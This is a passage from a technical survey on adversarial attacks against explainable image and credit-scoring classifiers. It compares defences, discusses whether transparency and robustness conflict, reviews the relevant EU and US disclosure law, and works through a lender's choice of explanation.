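This radius of 0.10 is tiny compared with the changes the attacks can make. With pixel values from 0 to 1, QuScore may move a 224 by 224 pixel colour image by up to 12.2, about 120 times as far. A change of 0.10 spread evenly over the image would alter each value by less than a tenth of a brightness level. Covering QuScore's full range with the same 75% threshold would take noise with a standard deviation of about 18, which would leave nothing of the photograph.

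Anani and colleagues tested 12 explainers on five ImageNet classifiers. For maps computed at the input pixels, their method certified almost no pixels for plain gradients, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients or gradient × input. It did best with LRP and with RISE, which covers random parts of the image and averages the results. Each certified map needs 100 explanations, so the method could require a lot of computation for a busy service.

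A certified map can still be useless. Anani and colleagues could certify many pixels in maps made from plain gradients at the last spatial layer of ResNet-18, but the maps showed almost the same grid pattern for every image.

Certified stability also doesn't help against attacks like ADV² and QuScore, which aim for a wrong label with an unchanged map. A stable map makes these attacks easier. AID instead makes the explainer's map change when someone tampers with the image. A provider therefore has to decide whether false explanations or wrong labels are the greater danger.

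Research on certified explanations is at an early stage. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) calls the literature "still emergent", and Sarpong and Commey still list certifiable attribution as an open direction in 2026.

### Which defence covers which attack

Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no single defence covers every way an attacker can obtain an explanation. The table shows which of these ways each defence covers, and whether it also covers attacks that try to fool the classifier or its explainer. Several entries are inferred from how a defence works, because nobody has tested most of these combinations.

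| Defence | Wrong label, normal map | Same label, changed map | Copying the model | Recovering private data | Routes to an explanation that it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AID | Helped in one test on RTS | May make it easier | No | No | None |
| Several explainers | Helps if the attacker doesn't target them all | May help, with the same limit | No, and reveals more | No, and reveals more | None |
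| Clipping, masking and noise | No | Untested | Little effect in one test of noise | Reduces membership inference; customers' records need heavy noise | Returned by the service, or leaked after alteration |
| Differentially private training | No | No | No | Training records only, with a strong guarantee only at small $\varepsilon$ | Any explanation computed only from the model |
| Private counterfactuals | No | No | Reduces the gain from counterfactuals | Some protection for training records | Returned by the service |
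| Query-stream detection | Long searches only | Long searches such as AttaXAI | Long, unusual query sequences | Little | Returned or derived through many similar queries |
| Adversarial training | Yes, often substantially | Not directly | No | No | None |
| Certified maps | No | Very small changes only | No | No | None |
| Access controls on reports | No | No | No | Customers' stored reports | Leaked from storage or in transit |

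## Whether transparency and robustness conflict

Several of the defences above work by giving users less explanation, or a noisier one, which suggests that security conflicts with at least one form of transparency. There are at least three forms. A service can return an explanation to everyone who sends a query. Its owner can let an auditor inspect the model under a duty of confidentiality. Or the owner can choose a model simple enough for people to follow without a separate explainer.

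"Robustness" also needs a definition. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, define the robustness of a classifier $F$ at an input $x$ as the distance to the nearest input that gets a different decision:

$$\rho(x) = \inf\{\|e\| : F(x+e) \ne F(x)\}$$

Publishing an explanation doesn't change the distance from an input to the nearest adversarial example, because the classifier stays the same. It can only make that example easier to find. An explanation interface can therefore make a system less secure without making its classifier less robust. Retraining does change the distance, so whether robust training makes explanations better or worse is a separate question.

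### Explanations for every user

Transparency may conflict with robustness because explanations carry information attackers can use, and more detailed explanations can carry more. In the studies that *SoK* reviews, more varied counterfactuals made models easier to copy, and extra class-specific maps made faces easier to reconstruct. But Oksuz and colleagues reject a general rule that richer explanations leak more. In their view, extra detail adds risk when it preserves the quantity an attack relies on.

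This leaves some room to give users what they need without helping attackers. A doctor who wants to know whether a classifier relied on the mole or on the skin around it can use a coarse saliency map without signs, but a PGD attacker needs the sign of the gradient at every pixel. The conflict is harder to avoid when users and attackers need the same information. For example, an honest applicant and a fraudster can both use a counterfactual explanation to learn what would get a loan approved.

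The opposing argument is that withholding explanations gives little protection, because attackers can often compute their own from the service's scores or from a source model. Secrecy is also a weak basis for security. The nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

The best reply to the first point is that derived explanations are often worse or take more queries to obtain. GreedyPixel saved far fewer queries with a source model's map than with the target's own, and BlackCAtt's map took more queries to produce than it saved. As for Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher's owner can replace a stolen key in seconds, but a classifier has no equivalent. A retrained classifier often has many of the same weaknesses, which is why adversarial examples transfer between models.

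Defenders of openness can answer that attackers can already fool hidden models without seeing explanations. This seems right for image classifiers. An attacker with a good source model can fool an ordinary image classifier in a handful of queries, so withholding the heat map protects very little if the attacker only needs the label to be wrong. The argument for withholding explanations is much stronger for small models of tabular data, where one exact gradient or two exact Shapley explanations can reveal a linear model.

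### What a defender gains by hiding a defence

The most direct measurement of a conflict concerns disclosing a model's defenses, not explaining its predictions. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) examines how much a defender loses by revealing whether a model has been hardened against adversarial examples. Across nine transfer attacks and 181 image classifiers, attackers did better on average when their source model and the target were both hardened or both unhardened.

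The table shows the share of ImageNet photographs that the target got wrong under one of these attacks, VNI-FGSM, including its ordinary mistakes.

| | Ordinary target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary source model** | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| **Hardened source model** | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender announces a hardened model, the attacker uses a hardened source and the target gets 36.41% wrong. If the defender keeps the choice secret, game theory recommends mixing the two. Let $q$ be the probability of using the ordinary model. The defender picks $q$ so that both source models work equally well for the attacker:

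$$58.16q + 30.01(1-q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1-q)$$

This gives $q \approx 0.215$ and an error rate of 36.07%, so secrecy lowers the defender's error rate by 0.34 percentage points. Across all nine attacks and two image collections, secrecy helped in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best attack, secrecy lowered the error rate by 0.18 points on ImageNet and made no difference on CIFAR-10.

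Fenaux and colleagues take this as a sign of a general trade-off between transparency and security. The effect is real but very small, and it arises because their game requires the transparent defender to announce and commit to one model. In a zero-sum game like this one, a defender could publish the whole policy ("we use the ordinary model 21.5% of the time") and lose nothing, as long as the random choice of model for each query stayed secret, much like the key in Kerckhoffs's principle.

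Secrecy helps more against a careless attacker. An attacker who wrongly assumed that the ImageNet target was an ordinary model would cause an error rate of 30.01% instead of 36.41%. But a defender can't count on that mistake, especially since attackers can learn from the experiment how to avoid it.

None of this tests explanations. The same method could, if researchers compared the attacker's best result with and without a returned map.

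### Access for auditors

Giving an auditor the full model conflicts with security much less than returning explanations to the public does, because an outsider who sends queries learns nothing new. The auditor can compute exact gradients, Shapley values and counterfactuals without the service releasing any of them.

The remaining risk is that an auditor's files leak, and these may reveal more than anything the public interface returns. *SoK* describes work by Cohen and others that identified training records from self-influence, a measure of how much a record affects the model's prediction for that same record. Computing self-influence requires privileged access of the kind an auditor might have, so Oksuz and colleagues recommend restricting auditors' privileges.

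*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) extends the joint attack on classifier and explainer from photographs to time series, such as sensor readings, and concludes that a stable explanation is "a misleading proxy for robustness". An audit that only checks whether similar inputs get similar explanations would pass a system vulnerable to this attack. The attack needs gradients from both the classifier and the explainer, so an auditor with full access could run it as a test, but most outsiders couldn't.

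### Models that are understandable by design

Some models need no explainer. For example, a lender might use a model that adds up points for income, debts and credit history and approves anyone above a threshold. Publishing the table of points gives everyone white-box access, including people who want to cheat. Whether the model is easy to fool is a separate matter that depends on how far a typical applicant is from the threshold and how easily applicants can falsify the inputs.

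Simplicity and robustness can go together. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) tests a model that combines many simple rules, and counts the different rules to measure how complex the model's explanation is. Training with more noise made the model more robust and its explanation shorter, but less accurate. If each rule has to hold with some margin, rules that depend on tiny differences drop out.

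A deep network can also have explanations built into its structure. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) presents a network that classifies inputs by comparing them with learned prototypes. Its robustness tests, on phishing websites, cover attacks on the label and attacks that change only the explanation. According to the paper, these tests don't establish general robustness against attackers who adapt to the explanation method. Building the explanation into the model removes the separate explainer, but an attacker can still search for inputs that make both the label and the explanation wrong.

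An organisation may keep a complicated model private and publish a simple imitation of it. *SoK* reports that Naretto and others found such an imitation can reveal more about who was in the training data than the original model does.

### Why robust training can produce cleaner maps

Robust training might improve the explanations themselves. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) noticed signs of this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, where they plotted loss gradients for ordinary and adversarially trained networks on handwritten digits and two sets of photographs. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other features a person would recognise. The researchers judged this by eye and called the experiments "only exploratory".

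Their theory deals mainly with accuracy, but it also suggests why the maps differ. Suppose one feature of the data matches the correct label 95% of the time, and 10,000 others each lean towards the label by an average of 0.03, with random noise of standard deviation 1. A classifier that averages the weak features is right 99.9% of the time. If an attacker shifts each of them by 0.06, the lean reverses and this classifier's accuracy falls to about 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature stays at 95%. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier here with at least 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under this attack.

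For a linear classifier, the weights are the gradient map. The accurate classifier's map is a faint, even grey over 10,000 features, while the robust classifier's map is a single bright point. Both maps are correct, but the robust one is easier to read because that classifier relies on fewer features.

Etmann and colleagues tried to make "easier to read" measurable. For a linear score $\langle x, z\rangle$ with no constant term, the distance to the decision boundary is

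$$\rho(x) = \frac{|\langle x, z\rangle|}{\|z\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\theta|$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the image $x$ and the gradient $z$. Take an image of two pixels, $(3, 4)$. If the gradient points along $(1, 0)$, the distance is 3. If it points along $(0.6, 0.8)$, the same direction as the image, the distance is 5, the largest possible. So a more robust linear classifier must have a gradient that looks more like the image. They call this similarity alignment.

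To test the idea on real networks, they trained 16 models on handwritten digits and fine-tuned ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with varying penalties on the size of the gradient. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median robustness. On digits, it rose and then levelled off. But within a single ImageNet model, an image's alignment had no visible correlation with its robustness, so a clean map doesn't indicate that a particular photograph is hard to attack.

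Alignment is also a doubtful measure of a good explanation. An edge detector would produce maps that closely resemble any photograph without using the classifier. Etmann and colleagues themselves warn against equating alignment with interpretability.

Newer theory explains a related property, sparsity, meaning that most of the map is close to zero. It appears in Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. The idea is simplest for a linear model. An attacker who may move every feature by at most $\varepsilon$ can change the score by

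$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

The weights $(1, 0)$ and $(0.7, 0.7)$ have almost the same Euclidean length, but with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attacker can move the first model's score by 0.10 and the second's by 0.14. Training against this attacker therefore favours models that concentrate their weight on few features.

Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer, using an objective closely related to standard adversarial training. As the data and the network grow and the allowed perturbation shrinks at suitable rates, the trained networks approach a classifier that, among those with the highest possible accuracy, minimises a combination of average gradient size (measured as above) and complexity. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, but in their experiments adversarially trained ResNets had sparser gradients on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.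 In a control that trained against attackers with a Euclidean limit, sparsity didn't increase, so the effect depends on the kind of attack used in training.

Sparser maps may make each explanation more useful to an attacker, because when importance is concentrated in a few pixels, a short list of the top pixels leaves out less of it. None of these papers tests this. The training that makes the maps sparser also makes the classifier harder to fool, and that effect probably matters more.

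### What newer tests of these maps found

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, confirm that robust networks have sparser maps, but they also found a cost. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an extra step that blurs the network's internal activations. These are the CIFAR-10 results for plain gradient maps:

| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
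|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| Sparsity (higher is sparser) | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Output-side instability (lower is better) | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |

The maps of the adversarially trained networks changed less when noise was added to the image. The last row of the table gives a different measure of stability, the change in the map divided by the change in the classifier's scores. By that measure, adversarial training made the maps slightly less stable on all three data sets. This may be because robust training makes a classifier's scores move less, which can raise the ratio even if the map moves no further than before.

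Bhusal and colleagues also showed maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a five-point scale, the students' average agreement that the map made them trust the classification was 2.02 for ordinary networks, 3.08 for adversarially trained ones and 3.14 with blurring. Yet the robust networks were about ten percentage points less accurate on unaltered images in both data sets. The students were responding to how clean the maps looked. This could help an attacker who produces a wrong label with a normal-looking map, because a cleaner map may attract less suspicion.

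A clean, stable explanation map can still show that the model relies on the wrong features. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) criticises earlier methods for preserving the shape of an explanation without guaranteeing that the model uses the right features. For example, photographs of hummingbirds often include a feeder, and a classifier that recognises the feeder instead of the bird could produce a stable map that highlights the feeder.

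Adversarial training tends to discard features that are useful but easy to manipulate. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) presents a method that preserves some of these features in image regions that people or an automatic method marked as important. The resulting models were more accurate on unaltered images than other adversarially trained models and about as robust. Marking important regions can therefore reduce the accuracy lost to adversarial training, although the markings guide the training and don't explain the finished model.

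### Training for stable explanations

The influence can also run the other way, from better explanations to better robustness. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, penalised large input gradients during training. In a common form of this penalty, the network minimises

$$\ell(f(x), y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x \ell(f(x), y)\|_2^2$$

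Reducing a network's input gradients makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the image and also changes the gradient map. Networks with smaller gradients resisted adversarial examples made for other models, and people rated the mistakes that attacks did cause as more understandable.

They also found that adversarial examples made for their networks fooled all the other models equally well. That hasn't held as a general rule for hardened source models. In the much larger comparison by Fenaux and colleagues, error rates for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks under attack were 49 percentage points higher with an ordinary source model than with the best hardened one. Most of the hardened models in that comparison were hardened in other ways, so the two results don't directly conflict.

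*Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020) goes further and trains directly for stable explanations, in some versions without adding an adversarial loss. It tests the classifiers against PGD, kinds of attack not used in training, and attacks on the explanation. It concludes that the right kind of explanation training also makes the classifier more robust. The kind of training matters because a stable explanation map alone doesn't stop the joint attacks described earlier.

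Researchers still dispute whether classification robustness and explanation robustness usually rise together, as the title of *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* (2024) suggests. They don't have to, since even a blank explanation map is stable. Stable explanations support robust classification only when training ties the map closely to the decision.

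### Using explanations to detect attacks

A provider can also use explanations to detect adversarial inputs. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, computed SHAP values for a classifier's internal layers and trained a second network to use them to distinguish normal images from adversarial ones. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the second network detected adversarial examples with high accuracy, including some from attacks it hadn't seen in training.

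The explanation-based detector, like a person checking heat maps, can catch attackers who control only the label. An attacker who knows about the detector can add its output to the attack's loss function, as Zhang and colleagues did with feature squeezing. Explanation-based detection is therefore most useful against attackers who don't expect it. A fair test would let the attacker optimise against the classifier and the detector together.

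This kind of detection doesn't require transparency, because the provider can compute the SHAP values internally without showing them to anyone. Returning them to users would enlarge the public attack surface by giving attackers feedback on how suspicious their images looked.

### What the law requires

None of the main legal duties in Europe or the United States requires a service to give users a numerical attribution map.

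| Rule | Who receives the information | What they must receive |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation that uses a high-risk system | Instructions, and enough information to interpret the output |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A person whom a decision based on certain high-risk systems harms | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 15 | A person subject to an automated decision | Meaningful information about the logic involved |
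| US Regulation B | A refused credit applicant | The specific principal reasons |

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and the threats it lists include adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Providers are therefore expected to explain a system and protect it at the same time. Credit scoring of individuals is on the high-risk list, but that entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The exclusion removes one source of pressure to explain fraud detectors, which face some of the most determined attackers.

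The dates when these duties take effect are less settled than the duties themselves. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied Articles 13, 15 and 86 to systems such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk requirements, including Articles 13 and 15, until December 2027 at the latest for these systems. The proposal did not delay the chapter containing Article 86, but that article depends on the high-risk category, which is defined in the chapter the proposal would delay. A lender should check the amended text for the date that binds it.

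The EU Court of Justice gave the clearest guidance on how detailed an explanation must be in case C-203/22, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of how the assessment had used her personal data. It could be enough to tell her to what extent changes in that data would have led to a different result, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough.

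The ruling also covers trade secrets. A company that considers the information secret must submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. National law can't exempt all trade secrets from disclosure. In disputed cases, an auditor in effect gets access to the information and the customer gets a simpler explanation.

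US law requires less detail. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, says that giving more than four reasons for a refusal is unlikely to help an applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If a credit score contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. The score is one number per person and doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

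### A lender's choice of explanation

Suppose a lender scores applicants by income and debts in thousands of pounds and credit history in years:

$$\text{score} = 0.5 \times \text{income} - 1 \times \text{debts} + 2 \times \text{history}$$

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 20. The average applicant has an income of £30,000, debts of £10,000 and a history of six years, and scores 17. Maya has an income of £28,000, debts of £14,000 and a history of seven years. She scores 14, so the lender refuses her.

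With independent features, Maya's exact Shapley values are $0.5 \times (28-30) = -1$ for income, $-1 \times (14-10) = -4$ for debts and $2 \times (7-6) = 2$ for history. They add up to $-3$, the difference between her score and the average. They show that debts lowered her score the most, but not what she would need to change to be approved. If she brought both her income and her debts to the average, she would score 19 and still be refused.

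With ranked reasons, Maya would see "debts, then income". Under the commentary to Regulation B, a lender may rank factors by how far the applicant's points for each fall below the average for all applicants. In a linear model like this one, that ranking is the same as the order of the negative Shapley values. The lender can therefore compute the exact values, keep them private and send Maya only their order.

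A counterfactual explanation would tell a rejected loan applicant that she would have been approved with debts of £8,000. That is the most useful answer if she wants to reapply. It leaves out other routes to approval, such as an income of £40,000, and it may no longer be true if the lender changes the model.

The three give an attacker very different information. Exact Shapley values for two made-up applicants who differ in every feature reveal all the weights and averages. About nine more applications would then locate the approval threshold to within 0.1 points in a range of 50. An attacker who also obtained Maya's report could work out her whole record, as in the earlier medical example.

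Ranked reasons also reveal information about the model, but more slowly. If an attacker starts from Maya's application and lowers the income, income becomes the first reason once it falls below £22,000, where each factor lowers the score by four points. Locating this threshold to within about £55 takes nine applications and gives the attacker one equation relating the two factors' weights and averages.

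Each counterfactual gives the attacker a point on the decision boundary, and at most four would reveal this linear model if they were exact. A counterfactual also tells a dishonest applicant what to claim. The lender can limit such lying by choosing features it verifies independently. Self-reported income would be a poor choice, but lying about debts on the form achieves nothing if a credit bureau supplies the figure.

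| Explanation | What Maya learns | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | How each factor compares with the average, but not how to get approved | The weights and averages from two replies, and Maya's record if her report leaks |
| Ranked reasons | What counted against her most, but not by how much | One comparison between factors after about nine applications |
| Counterfactual | One change that would have got her approved | A point on the boundary, and what to falsify |

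It would be sensible for this lender to send ranked reasons with every refusal, offer one counterfactual based on a verified feature, and reserve exact Shapley values for auditors. US law requires reasons in ranked form, and a counterfactual is close to what the EU court suggested could be enough. The lender could round the debt target down to £7,500, which would still get Maya approved while slightly obscuring the exact boundary. Maya loses very little by not seeing the Shapley values, which were the least useful explanation to her and the most useful to an attacker.
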